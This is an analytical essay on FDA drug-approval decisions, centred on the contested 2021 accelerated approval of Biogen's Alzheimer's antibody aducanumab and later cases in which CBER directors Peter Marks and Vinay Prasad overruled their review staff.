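More than six million Americans have Alzheimer's disease. One of its defining features is plaque, clumps of a protein called amyloid beta that build up in the brain. Aducanumab is an antibody that binds to these clumps and helps clear them. Many scientists believed amyloid drives the disease, but several earlier drugs that targeted amyloid had failed in large trials.

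Biogen began two trials of identical design in 2015, Study 301 and Study 302. Each compared a low dose and a high dose of aducanumab with a placebo over 18 months in patients with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. The main measure was an 18-point scale of thinking and everyday functioning, on which a higher score is worse. Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019 after an interim analysis of about half the patients predicted that the trials would fail.

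The investigators had kept collecting data while that analysis was under way, and the fuller results looked different. In Study 302, patients on the high dose worsened by 0.39 points less than those on placebo, a 22 percent slower decline, according to the FDA's summary memorandum (2021). If the drug did nothing, a difference that large would occur by chance about once in eighty trials (p = 0.012). Patients on the high dose also did better on the secondary measures of memory and daily living. In Study 301, patients on the high dose did 2 percent worse than those on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.83). Patients on the low dose did slightly better than those on placebo in both trials, but the differences were not statistically significant.

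The FDA's neuroscience staff had two main explanations for why the two trials conflicted. One was dosing. The antibody can cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain, especially in carriers of a gene variant called ApoE ε4, so Biogen at first limited carriers to a lower dose. It raised their dose partway through the trials. Study 301 had enrolled more of its patients by then, so fewer of them received the full course. Patients who had the chance to receive all 14 full doses fared about equally well in the two trials. The other explanation was bad luck, because a few patients who declined unusually fast were in Study 301's high-dose group. Without them, the 2 percent worsening became a 6 percent improvement.

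Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, accepted neither explanation. Both came from analyses that the reviewers and Biogen devised after seeing the results, and some of the comparisons did not preserve the random assignment that makes a trial trustworthy. He also thought the explanations fitted the data poorly. If a higher dose worked better, patients on the high dose in Study 301 should have done better than those on the low dose, but they did not. Patients without the gene variant had received the full dose from the start, yet they seemed to benefit less than carriers. Massie suspected that Study 302 had succeeded partly because its placebo group declined faster after the change in dosing.

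Biogen also relied on Study 103, a small early trial in which patients on higher doses declined more slowly. Its main purpose was to test safety and find a dose, and Massie did not think it should outweigh a large trial that had failed.

### A year of joint work with Biogen

In May 2019 Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neurology reviewers, discussed the stopped aducanumab trials with Biogen's head of research at a conference. At a formal meeting in June, the FDA and the company agreed to analyze the data together. Over the next year the two sides had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce. The FDA had no official record of what was said in at least 66 of them, and Biogen kept the notes of the working meetings.

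The FDA had a reasonable case for close contact with Biogen. The data were unusual, the disease has no treatment that stops it, and FDA policy encourages staff to advise companies. The working group began with five possible conclusions, including that the drug was ineffective and that Biogen should run another trial. An internal FDA review from May 2021 found that the contacts were appropriate but that their extent "exceeded the norm in some respects". The House investigators published much of that review in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), along with minutes of internal meetings.

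The more serious problem was that the FDA's scientists became divided while some of them worked with the company. In September 2019, Massie told an internal meeting of statisticians that the evidence fell short of the legal standard. The next month, the neurology staff told Biogen that the evidence pointed toward full approval. Around then, they stopped inviting the statisticians to the working group. The neurology staff saw the remaining analyses as pharmacology and thought the statisticians were uneasy with exploratory work, while Massie said some of the analyses went well beyond pharmacology. According to the statisticians, Dunn told them in July 2020 that they did not need to review Study 301, the trial that had failed.

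The disagreement then affected the briefing materials the advisory committee received. Dunn's office and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document, a format the FDA had previously used only for cancer drugs. The statisticians saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due. In October, FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and put it in the company's section, so committee members would read it as Biogen's. Massie's dissenting review appeared in an appendix that began on page 246.

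The internal review concluded that a joint document "was not an appropriate approach in this instance". It also found that nobody had taken the disagreement to the center director before the committee met, although CDER's Equal Voice policy would have allowed it. The director of the Office of New Drugs learned of the disagreement only at about the time the materials were due. By then, staff had promised a decision by December and thought a delay would make meeting that deadline very difficult.

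Before the approval, Public Citizen (2020) complained to the FDA that the collaboration had "dangerously compromised" the independence of the reviewers. The records do not show that Biogen compromised anyone's judgment, and Dunn already thought highly of Study 302 before most of the joint work began. But a team that has spent a year trying to explain a company's failed trial is badly placed to judge the explanation.

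### The votes of November 2020

The committee met online on 6 November and voted on four questions.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard to Study 301, provide strong evidence that aducanumab works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103 provide supportive evidence that it works? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Has Biogen presented strong evidence of an effect on the underlying biology of Alzheimer's? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
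| In light of the exploratory analyses and the other evidence, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

In the first question, the FDA asked members to judge the successful trial, Study 302, without considering the failed one. Most still voted no, and in the discussion they said they could not separate the two trials. Members also doubted that the benefit in Study 302 was large enough to matter to patients. They generally dismissed the exploratory analyses and largely agreed with Massie's presentation, even though Dunn had opened the meeting with a strong case for approval.

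On the third question, nobody on the committee denied that the drug affected the biology of the disease. Most members accepted that it reduced plaque but were skeptical that this helped patients. The FDA never asked them whether plaque reduction alone could justify approval, and Dunn told them that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy".

### How accelerated approval works

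Accelerated approval, which the FDA had also used for eteplirsen, can rely on a surrogate endpoint, in this case the amount of plaque on a brain scan. The company still needs substantial evidence that its drug changes the surrogate, but that change need only be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA can also rely on a clinical measure available earlier than the outcome patients ultimately care about. The pathway is for serious conditions in which the drug offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments.

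A surrogate endpoint saves time when it responds to treatment sooner than the disease does. It can mislead if it is only a by-product of the disease, if treatment comes too late for changing it to help, or if the drug does harm that it doesn't reflect. Even strong evidence that a drug changes a surrogate cannot rule out any of these problems.

Aducanumab was an odd candidate for accelerated approval because Biogen had already measured the clinical outcome in two large trials. In the FDA's summary memorandum, Dunn's office acknowledged that using accelerated approval to rescue a failed study is typically inappropriate, since such a study usually offers little sign of benefit and a poorly understood surrogate. The office considered aducanumab different because Study 302 had shown a benefit and scientists know a good deal about amyloid.

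The FDA had listed accelerated approval among the five options in 2019 but did not seriously pursue it for the first nine months of the formal review. In March and April 2021, the neuroscience office took the application to the Medical Policy and Program Review Council, a group of senior CDER officials that advises on difficult cases. Most members thought the evidence fell short of the standard for ordinary approval, and most recommended a third trial. One warned that approving an ineffective drug would be worse than failing to approve an effective one, since millions of people might take it for no benefit and some would suffer brain swelling.

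One senior leader suggested accelerated approval because patients badly needed a treatment. The minutes record no further discussion of whether that pathway suited aducanumab. Some press accounts, such as Advisory Board (2021), wrongly reported that the council had found the drug's effect on amyloid sufficient for accelerated approval, but the minutes contain no such conclusion. On 28 April, three weeks after the council's second meeting, the FDA told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval.

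### Who approved aducanumab, and who objected

The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021. Dunn, by then director of the Office of Neuroscience, issued the approval letter, and no one more senior had to sign for a new drug of this kind. He also signed the summary memorandum with his colleagues Teresa Buracchio, Sally Yasuda and Eric Bastings. Peter Stein, director of the Office of New Drugs, and Patrizia Cavazzoni, the director of CDER, each filed a memorandum agreeing with the decision (Wonder, 2021, *Aducanumab (Aduhelm) information*).

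Declining the committee's advice was not an override. The separate disagreement among the staff was less one-sided than the one over eteplirsen. Kevin Krudys, the clinical reviewer, thought Study 302 "exceptionally persuasive" and recommended standard approval. The clinical pharmacologists did too, but Massie recommended against any approval.

Cavazzoni met senior officials on 26 April to discuss the plan. She supported accelerated approval, as did Peter Marks, the director of CBER, and Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer center and had long experience with the pathway. The heads of clinical pharmacology and medical policy agreed. ShaAvhrée Buckman-Garner, whose office included both the statisticians and the clinical pharmacologists, said she understood the arguments on each side. Sylva Collins, the director of biostatistics, dissented because she saw too little evidence for any kind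 of approval, including accelerated approval.

The FDA's leaders overruled the statisticians, but they also granted less than the clinical reviewers had recommended. In a memorandum quoted by MM+M, Stein wrote that the clinical evidence was "short of what we would require for standard approval". On that point he was closer to Massie and the committee than to Krudys, but he disagreed with Massie and the committee about what the FDA should do next.

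Collins ran a parallel office and had no authority to sign or block the decision. Once Cavazzoni backed the plan, a dissenting statistician could appeal only on procedural grounds, as Unger did in 2016.

### Was amyloid a good enough surrogate?

The FDA began its case with the biology of Alzheimer's. Amyloid plaque is present in every case, it appears years before symptoms, and inherited mutations that disrupt amyloid cause the disease in some families. In all three trials, aducanumab removed plaque, and it removed more at higher doses and over longer periods. Patients also had changes in tau, another protein involved in the disease, which suggested that the drug affected more than plaque.

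The agency's strongest argument was that, across the arms of the three trials, groups that lost more plaque generally declined more slowly. The clinical pharmacologists found a similar pattern in the published results of six other antibodies. Those that barely reduced plaque had failed to slow the disease, and those that cleared more tended to do better. On this view, earlier failures did not count heavily against aducanumab, because many of the failed drugs had removed little plaque or had been given to patients at later stages of the disease. Two of the antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, were still in development, and Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* called the FDA's use of their data unusual. The data were still relevant, and some of the donanemab results had appeared only after the committee met.

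A third trial would also take years, and a patient with mild dementia could lose the chance to benefit in the meantime. Patients and caregivers had told the FDA that they would accept some uncertainty. Cavazzoni said accelerated approval was meant for drugs with "an expectation of clinical benefit despite some residual uncertainty", according to Alzforum. It would let patients have the drug while Biogen ran the extra trial.

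These are serious arguments, and they should have gone to the committee. They are weakest on Study 301, where high-dose patients lost a good deal of plaque but did no better than patients on placebo. The most direct test of the surrogate, in a large trial of the same drug, had therefore failed. Dunn's office described this group as an exception to the general pattern, but the group was one of only a few data points, and the FDA's reason for setting it aside relied on the same exploratory analyses that the committee had rejected.

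The statisticians also found little or no relationship in Study 302 between how much plaque individual patients lost and how they fared. They thought the pattern across studies depended heavily on the small Study 103. The pharmacologists replied that comparing individuals can hide a real effect, because patients differ in many ways other than their treatment, and that the standard method was to compare randomized groups. I think the pharmacologists had the stronger argument in general, but it does not account for the high-dose result in Study 301, which also came from a randomized group.

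The pharmacologists and statisticians also disagreed about whether chance could explain the results. The pharmacologists ran simulations and concluded that an ineffective drug would almost never produce all of them. The statisticians objected that the simulations gave new weight to secondary measures after everyone knew the results, and left out some of the ways a false positive could arise. Both errors would make the evidence look stronger than it was.

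The approval was also hard to reconcile with the FDA's own 2018 guidance, in which the agency wrote that there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on such biomarkers would predict a clinical benefit. New data can justify a change of mind, and the FDA said it had relied on data from three drug programs. But it had known of some of the lecanemab results since 2018, and could have reconvened the committee to discuss the rest.

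On the day of the approval, Dunn told the committee's chair in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (2021) that members had not directly discussed the accelerated approval pathway because the meeting had focused on clinical benefit. That is accurate, but his own office had set the focus. If they had been asked about the pathway, members who doubted the link between plaque and symptoms might well have voted no again. The FDA could still have approved the drug, but it would have had to answer their objections to the argument it was actually using.

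### Resignations, investigations and withdrawal

Three committee members resigned within weeks of the approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Several large medical centers and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer the drug.

The label added to the anger because the FDA had approved aducanumab for "the treatment of Alzheimer's disease", although the trials had enrolled only patients in its early stages. The House investigators found that the FDA itself had suggested the broad wording as early as 2020. Biogen accepted it, though some of its staff worried that the company would lose credibility. The FDA argued that the antibody would bind to amyloid at any stage, and that patients who started early should not fall outside the label as their disease progressed. A month after approval, the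 FDA revised the label at Biogen's request to say that treatment should start in patients with mild disease.

Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year and expected Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, to cover more than 85 percent of its target patients. In December 2021 it announced a cut to $28,200. Sales in 2021 totaled $3 million. In April 2022 Medicare decided to cover the drug only for patients in approved or federally supported studies, and within weeks Biogen dismantled most of its sales operation. Medicare had in effect demanded the evidence that the FDA had agreed to wait for. The FDA's approval stood, but few patients could get the drug without Medicare coverage.

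The House investigators published their report in December 2022, after spending 18 months on the inquiry and obtaining more than 500,000 pages of documents. They called the FDA's review "rife with irregularities" and criticized the poor records, the joint briefing document and the late change of approval pathway. They recommended that the FDA record every substantive contact with a company, set rules for joint briefing documents and update its Alzheimer's guidance. The FDA had already proposed the first two changes in its internal review and was still implementing them in August 2022.

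The HHS inspector general opened a broader inquiry into accelerated approval in August 2021. Its first report, in September 2022, raised concerns about delays in the trials that companies must run after approval. Aducanumab illustrated the problem, since the FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to finish its confirmatory trial. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial, before the trial had resolved the uncertainty about the drug's benefit.

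### What later antibodies add

Lecanemab, which Biogen developed with the Japanese company Eisai, gave the amyloid theory much better support. In September 2022 the companies announced that it had slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's. The FDA has since granted standard approval to both lecanemab and Eli Lilly's donanemab. These results make the agency's view of amyloid look more reasonable than many critics thought in 2021, and they suggest that the modest benefit in Study 302 could have been real.

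Anti-amyloid antibodies bind to different forms of amyloid and differ in dosing and side effects, so a benefit from one does not prove a benefit from another. Roche's gantenerumab also targets amyloid, and it failed to slow decline in two large trials in 2022. That failure may be weaker evidence against plaque removal as a surrogate endpoint if the drug removed little plaque, which is a reason to judge each drug on its own data. The FDA has moved toward this approach in later draft guidance, which allows surrogate endpoints for Alzheimer's drugs but makes their acceptance depend on the details of each program, according to Pink Sheet's *As Aducanumab's US FDA Review Progressed, Support Grew For Accelerated Approval*.

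The later drugs do not show that the committee was wrong, either. Its members had voted on whether Biogen's trials showed that aducanumab worked, and Stein himself agreed that the clinical evidence fell short of the ordinary standard. Lecanemab's makers won over many doubters by running another large trial, as most of the FDA's internal council had recommended for aducanumab.

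## When a center director overrules the review team

A clinical reviewer supported approving aducanumab, but sometimes the head of a center overrules the reviewers, as Woodcock did with eteplirsen. Two directors of CBER, the biologics center, did this between 2023 and 2025. Peter Marks approved a gene therapy that his reviewers wanted to turn down, then expanded the approval to many more patients. Vinay Prasad restricted COVID-19 vaccines that his reviewers considered suitable for anyone aged 12 or older.

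### How a director overrules staff

A center director who disagrees with the reviewers can sign the decision in their place, without persuading them or editing their reviews. When Marks and Prasad did this, each wrote a memorandum for the file that listed what he had read, noted where he agreed with the reviewers and explained why he had reached a different conclusion. The staff's reviews also stayed in the file.

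A director can also agree with the staff that a product deserves approval but change who may use it. The center narrows a label by asking the company to rewrite its own request. Novavax amended the use it was applying for on the same day Prasad signed his memorandum. The FDA then approved exactly the use in the amended request, so Novavax had no refusal to challenge. The director can press for an extra trial in the same way, as a commitment the company makes to get approval.

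A director can step in even before the review begins. If an application is not complete enough to file, the agency can send the company a "refuse-to-file" letter. A director who sends one against the staff's advice prevents them from reviewing the application. The FDA must publish its scientific reviews within weeks of approving a novel drug, but when it refuses to file an application, there are no such reviews for the public to read.

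### How often reviewers and supervisors disagree

Researchers have measured disagreement inside the FDA, but not how often center directors overrule their staff. The main study, *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), examined the published files for all 174 novel drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. It found a recorded disagreement in 42 of them (24 percent), usually over matters such as warnings, follow-up studies or label wording. In 12 files (7 percent), officials disagreed about whether to approve the product.

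In those disputes over approval, the more senior officials were usually in favor. Medical reviewers opposed approval in five of the six disputes that involved them, and statisticians in three of four. Division directors opposed it in one of nine, and office directors in none of five. The study included only products that the FDA approved, so it excluded any drug that reviewers supported but a director refused. The pattern therefore doesn't show that senior officials are generally more lenient.

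The study also did not count center directors separately, and it could find only disagreements that somebody had written down. In an older report by Public Citizen, an FDA medical officer described two drugs that were "both approved without consulting me". A dispute like that might not appear in the file.

In *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*, Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues (2023) followed the same 174 products after approval. They found that the FDA later took safety action on 38 percent of the products with a recorded disagreement and 62 percent of the others. The disputed products were also more likely to carry the FDA's most serious kind of warning from the start. Disagreement about a drug may therefore lead the agency to deal with its risks earlier, but the study shows only an association. Most of the disagreements also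 concerned details on which nobody overruled a whole team.

The FDA can also change its mind without new data. Perrine Janiaud and colleagues at Stanford studied 22 "close call" applications that the agency had first judged too weak on effectiveness. The FDA approved seven of them after reinterpreting the original evidence, according to HealthDay's *Precedent Needed for FDA Approval Decisions When Evidence Lacking* (2021). Schneider (2021) noted in *Review highlights lack of consistency in FDA's 'close call' approvals* that the approval files never cited the reasoning in past decisions. This makes it hard to tell whether a director is applying the FDA's usual standard or departing from it.

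### Marks and the first approval of Elevidys

Elevidys is Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the disease that eteplirsen also treats. A virus carries the therapy into the muscles, but the full dystrophin gene is too large to fit inside the virus, so Sarepta used a shortened gene. The muscles use this gene to make "micro-dystrophin", a protein about a third the size of normal dystrophin. Marks and his reviewers disagreed about whether this protein helps patients.

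In 2023 Sarepta had one randomized trial, Study 102, which enrolled 41 boys aged 4 to 7. In *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Marks accepted most of the reviewers' assessment. The company's other two studies had no placebo group, and he wrote that comparing their patients with untreated patients elsewhere was "not helpful" because the disease and its care vary so much. He also agreed that Study 102 showed no benefit overall or among boys aged 6 and 7.

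Marks disagreed with the reviewers about the 4- and 5-year-olds. The trial's main measure was the North Star Ambulatory Assessment, a 34-point scale of movements such as standing, walking and climbing. Treated boys in this age group gained 4.3 points on average, compared with 1.9 for those on placebo. Boys who made more micro-dystrophin also tended to do better, although Marks had these data for only eight treated boys.

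Citeline's *Sarepta's Elevidys* reported that the clinical, statistical and clinical pharmacology reviewers all recommended a complete response letter because they considered the exploratory analysis of the youngest boys insufficient. Anyone who divides a failed trial into enough groups is likely to find one that seems to have benefited. Marks replied that boys with Duchenne often improve until about age 6 and then decline, perhaps because the damage to their muscles has become irreversible, so a treatment might work only in younger boys. He added that for a fatal disease with few treatments, the FDA could accept a greater risk of being wrong.

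Marks had some support from an outside advisory committee, which had voted 8 to 6 for accelerated approval, though some members who voted yes had doubts about the clinical evidence. In June 2023 the FDA approved Elevidys for 4- and 5-year-olds who could walk. Marks left out older children because the treatment can leave a patient with antibodies that block later gene therapies of the same type, and an older boy given a drug that doesn't work may not have time to wait for one that does.

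### The failed trial and the wider label

The 2023 approval depended on a larger trial, Study 301, to confirm that the treatment worked. The trial enrolled 125 boys aged 4 to 7 and failed on its main measure. After a year, the treated boys were ahead of the placebo group by 0.65 points on the North Star scale, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.2441). The 4- and 5-year-olds were ahead by 1.32 points, which was not statistically significant, and the 6- and 7-year-olds by only 0.06.

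Marks nevertheless decided in June 2024 to widen the approval, relying mainly on timed tests. Treated boys improved more than the placebo group by 0.64 seconds in getting up from the floor, 0.42 seconds over ten meters and 0.36 seconds in climbing four stairs. The FDA had accepted time to rise and the four-stair climb as main measures of success when it approved two other Duchenne drugs. Marks cited this precedent, and it helps his case because Study 301 would have succeeded if Sarepta had chosen time to rise as its main measure.

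But Sarepta had not chosen it in advance as its main measure. With enough measures, some will look good by chance, so a company names its main one beforehand so that it can't pick the most flattering afterwards. Marks could fairly reply that three timed tests pointed the same way, but that is less impressive than it sounds, because a boy who stands up faster will often climb faster too.

In a memorandum quoted by MedCity News, the reviewers wrote that the totality of the data "does not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness" in patients of any age who could walk. They also noted that the randomized trials had included no patients who had lost the ability to walk. According to Public Citizen, the FDA's clinical review recorded that Marks was approving the application "by overriding" the review team.

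Marks had very little evidence for patients who could no longer walk. Sarepta had measured micro-dystrophin in eight of them. It had also tested arm function in six, where it declined by 3.8 points, compared with 6.3 points in a separate group of 54 untreated patients. Marks had dismissed this kind of outside comparison a year earlier. He also did not return to his worry about antibodies, except to note that possibly better gene therapies had not been approved yet. His main argument was that the treatment works the same way in all patients, so if micro-dystrophin predicted benefit in boys who could walk, it probably would in those who could not.

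The evidence for that link was also weak. In the 17 boys from Study 301 with the relevant data, micro-dystrophin levels accounted for about a third of the variation in walking speed and stair climbing. The levels had no clear relationship with the time to rise from the floor, the measure on which the treatment had looked best.

Under the new label, Elevidys had traditional approval for patients aged 4 and older who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. In 2025, two boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after receiving it. That November, the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about liver injury and limited the label to patients who can walk.

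Marks and his reviewers had disagreed about whether Elevidys worked but agreed about its safety, so the deaths do not settle their scientific argument. The trial had shown some sign of liver risk. Fifteen treated boys had raised levels of an enzyme that can signal liver damage, compared with two on placebo, and one treated boy had a serious liver injury. But doubt about whether a treatment works matters more when it can kill, and the FDA eventually withdrew Elevidys from the group for which Marks had the least evidence.

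### Prasad and the Novavax license

Marks was forced out in 2025 over disagreements with Kennedy, according to the Marshall Independent's *FDA vaccine official restricted COVID vaccine approvals* (2025). His successor, Prasad, was an academic cancer researcher well known for criticizing the FDA's approval of COVID-19 boosters for healthy adults and children.

By then the staff had finished reviewing Novavax's vaccine, which people had been receiving under an emergency authorization. In *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action*, Wolfgang (2025), the chair of the review committee, recommended full approval for everyone aged 12 and older. He dated his summary 1 April 2025, the FDA's deadline for a decision. The staff did not think any issue in the application called for an advisory committee.

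FDA did not issue the approval that day. According to its *Addendum to the Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (2025), the interim head of CBER and another official, whose title the agency redacted, asked for a pause. On 17 April the center director's office asked Novavax for another trial. Prasad discussed a narrower use with the company on 7 May, and requests for a new label followed on 9 and 15 May. On 16 May he signed a memorandum that limited the vaccine to people 65 and older and people 12 to 64 with a condition that put them at high risk.

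In *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Prasad (2025) accepted that the original COVID-19 vaccine trials in 2020 and 2021 had shown that the vaccines prevented illness, but he objected to the evidence for the updated vaccines. Companies had tested these mainly by measuring antibodies, and nobody had established how much protection a given rise in antibodies provides. Other support came from observational studies, which can mislead because people who seek extra doses often differ from those who don't in ways that make them healthier.

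He also argued that the share of infected people who die had fallen about tenfold, and that by 2022 it was below 0.007 percent in adults under 73 with no other illness. With the risk of death that low, he reasoned, even a rare side effect could outweigh the vaccine's benefit for a healthy person. Under the agreement, Novavax would run a placebo-controlled trial in healthy people aged 50 to 64, and good results could support a wider label later.

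Some of this disagreement was about what to do with the same facts. The staff had noticed slightly more strokes and irregular heartbeats among vaccinated people than among those on placebo. They searched the national database of side-effect reports, found no sign of a problem and asked Novavax for follow-up studies. Prasad thought the trials were too small to rule out a real risk and treated the imbalance as another reason to narrow the label.

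His point about healthy people is reasonable, since a young adult with some immunity stands to gain much less from a vaccine now than in 2021. But it is a better argument for not recommending the vaccine to everyone than for leaving healthy people off the license. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention makes such recommendations separately. Doctors can still give a vaccine outside its label, but this may complicate insurance coverage and liability protection.

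### The "Center Director Override Memo"

Two weeks later Prasad did the same to Moderna's new COVID-19 vaccine, mNEXSPIKE, in a document headed "Center Director Override Memo". The FDA's staff summary, also dated 30 May, records the changes Prasad required but keeps the review committee's own recommendation, so readers can compare the two.

| Issue | Review committee | Prasad |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The vaccine did at least as well as an older Moderna vaccine, within the trial's margin | Nobody knew how well the older vaccine worked by then, so matching it showed little |
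| Myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle | No cases in the trials; Moderna to study the risk after approval | The largest trial vaccinated only 5,706 people with it, too few to rule out rare harms |
| Threat from COVID-19 | Still among the leading causes of death in the US | Severe outcomes had become far less likely |
| Who should be eligible | Anyone aged 12 or older who has had a COVID-19 vaccine before | Of that group, those aged 65 or older, or aged 12 to 64 and at high risk |

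Prasad's objection to the comparison with the older vaccine is a good one, because a new product can match an old one and still be of little use if the old one has stopped working well. But *Center Director Override Memo* (Prasad, 2025) does not discuss the FDA staff's quantitative assessment of benefits and risks, which had supported approval from age 12.

By the time Prasad overruled the Moderna reviewers, he had already announced the policy that decided the outcome. On 20 May he and Makary, then the commissioner, had published a plan in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to limit COVID-19 vaccines to older and high-risk people unless companies produced new trial data. Marks had overruled his staff on how to read one company's data, whereas Prasad was applying a rule to a whole class of products, and the reviewers of any one vaccine could do little about it. In July he limited the use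 of Spikevax, Moderna's older vaccine, in children aged 6 months to 11 years to those at high risk. In August he asked Novavax to commit to two more studies.

A health department spokesperson told CBS News, in *RFK Jr.'s FDA officials overrode career staff to limit COVID shots*, that describing Prasad as overruling the FDA's scientists was "a distortion of the facts". The spokesperson said he had "evaluated the totality of the evidence" and that his judgment was not political. His judgment may not have been political, since his memoranda make a scientific argument. But it is hard to deny that he overruled the scientists when he himself had put the word "override" at the top of the page.

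His supporters could also point to Marks, whose approval of COVID-19 boosters in 2021 Makary has often criticized. The two directors' reasoning is compatible, even though their decisions differed. Marks thought a deadly disease with few treatments justified accepting weaker evidence, and Prasad thought a low risk of severe illness called for stronger evidence.

### Moderna's flu vaccine

In February 2026, Prasad personally sent Moderna a letter refusing to review its mRNA flu vaccine. David Kaslow, who ran CBER's vaccine office, and other staff had judged the application fit for review, according to a STAT News report cited by BioSpace.

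The previous November, in an email to CBER staff that BioCentury published, Prasad (2025) had said he planned to demand randomized trials before approving most vaccines and to revise the framework for annual flu vaccines. He based the wider changes partly on a claim that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least 10 children. An announcement like this can have more effect than any single override, because reviewers learn from it in advance which applications their director is likely to reject.

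The refusal lasted eight days. Makary discussed the matter with President Trump, the FDA met Moderna, and the company submitted an amended application seeking approval according to patients' age. The agency accepted it and promised a decision by 5 August. It also scheduled an advisory committee meeting for 18 June on use in people aged 50 and older (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). Moderna thus got the review that the staff had originally thought it should have.

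However, the refusal ended after political and industry pressure and a conversation between the commissioner and the President, not through a successful appeal by staff. Few companies could count on such intervention, and no reviewer could. The same pressure could also have saved an application that deserved to fail.

### The uniQure dispute

The dispute over AMT-130, uniQure's experimental gene therapy for Huntington's disease, fits less easily with a policy of asking for more evidence when a disease is mild. Huntington's is fatal, and no approved drug slows it. Marks might have accepted much uncertainty in this case, but Prasad and Makary maintained that uniQure's data were not enough even to support an application.

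Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*, lists AMT-130 among the products that Prasad denied or delayed by overruling reviewers. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board accused Prasad of undermining Trump's promise to bring treatments to patients faster, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Most critics of Marks attacked him from the opposite side.

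After Prasad and Makary left the FDA, the agency withdrew its objection. A later edition of RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that this cleared the way for uniQure to apply for accelerated approval in the third quarter of 2026. The reviewers would still have to judge whether the drug works, but the company could not reach that stage while the two officials objected.

### What outsiders can check

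When a director writes down the reasons for an override, other people can find mistakes in them. Marks, for instance, compared Elevidys's effects with published estimates of the smallest change that matters to patients. He reported that the speed of rising from the floor improved by 0.4 rises per second, with a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.07. The 0.4 must be an error, because it lies outside its own interval. He probably meant 0.04, which would still exceed the threshold of 0.023 that he cited, but by much less.

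In the Novavax memorandum, Prasad cited two analyses suggesting that vaccinating low-risk people did net harm. One concerned Pfizer's vaccine, which works differently from Novavax's. Prasad and Makary helped write the other, and Tracy Beth Høeg, then Makary's special assistant, helped write both. In the Moderna memorandum, the same claim has the same two footnote numbers, but they point to Prasad and Makary's own article about their vaccine policy. This looks like a copying error. These problems don't refute Prasad's argument, but they show how much he relied on a small group that included himself.

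The written record is less clear about who made the decision. Prasad joined the FDA in May 2025, but the pause on Novavax's approval and the first request for another trial both came in April, so his memorandum justifies a decision that other people had begun. CBS News identified one of the people who requested the changes as the commissioner's special assistant, the post that Høeg held, but the FDA's own addendum redacts that person's identity.

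Neither director needed anyone else's agreement before he acted, though Marks did consult senior colleagues at CBER and CDER. Publishing the reasons also comes too late to change the decision, and there may be little to publish when a director refuses a product. In July 2025 the FDA rejected a cell therapy from Capricor, also for Duchenne. BioSpace reported that Prasad pushed aside the head of the office responsible and her deputy, but outsiders have no approval file in which to compare their views with his.

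### One person in two posts

In June 2025 Prasad also became the FDA's top medical and science officer, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *This Week at FDA*. CBS News wrote that he took over the roles of senior officials who had left or lost their posts. He now belonged to the commissioner's office, which he answered to as center director.

The FDA's appeal process is designed for the center director and the chief scientist to be different people. The chief scientist chairs the board that hears appeals against a center director, and in that role Borio told Califf that she disagreed with Woodcock about eteplirsen. If Prasad's second job included the chief scientist's duties, he would have chaired the board hearing a reviewer's appeal against him.

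The board's recusal rule would probably have kept him out of such a case, but the commissioner would still have had no independent chief scientist to consult. Outside a formal appeal, no similar rule would have stopped Makary from asking his chief medical and scientific officer whether a decision the same man had made as head of CBER was sound.

Reviewers may also have had more reason to keep quiet. BioSpace reported that by early 2026 Prasad was under investigation over allegations that he had berated staff and retaliated against reviewers who questioned his decisions. Even if the allegations were false, a reviewer who feared retaliation from the center director would have found it harder to seek help from the commissioner's office while he also held a senior post there.

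## The commissioner's office and the priority voucher council

Prasad's second post was in the commissioner's office, which by custom stays out of decisions on individual products. Califf followed this custom in 2016, when he let Woodcock's decision on eteplirsen stand because he thought it inappropriate for a political appointee to reverse it. Commissioners who share his view set policy and leave the centers to apply it.

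Commissioners keep every power they delegate, so they leave individual applications to others by custom rather than by law. The custom probably survives because a commissioner who decides one company's application can expect calls about everyone else's. But commissioners can abandon it without anyone's approval, and the office had already broken it in the long dispute over Plan B, the emergency contraceptive.

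Under Makary, the FDA gave the commissioner's office a regular role in reviewing selected drugs. New rules made the commissioner the chair of the meetings where reviewers presented their findings, and gave his senior advisers a vote.

### Vouchers for national priorities

The FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program in June 2025. It promised voucher holders a decision in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one of five priorities: responding to a public health crisis, delivering an innovative treatment, meeting a large unmet need, bringing manufacturing back to the United States, or making medicines more affordable. Holders could submit applications in parts and had more contact with FDA staff, but could not sell the voucher or use it for another product.

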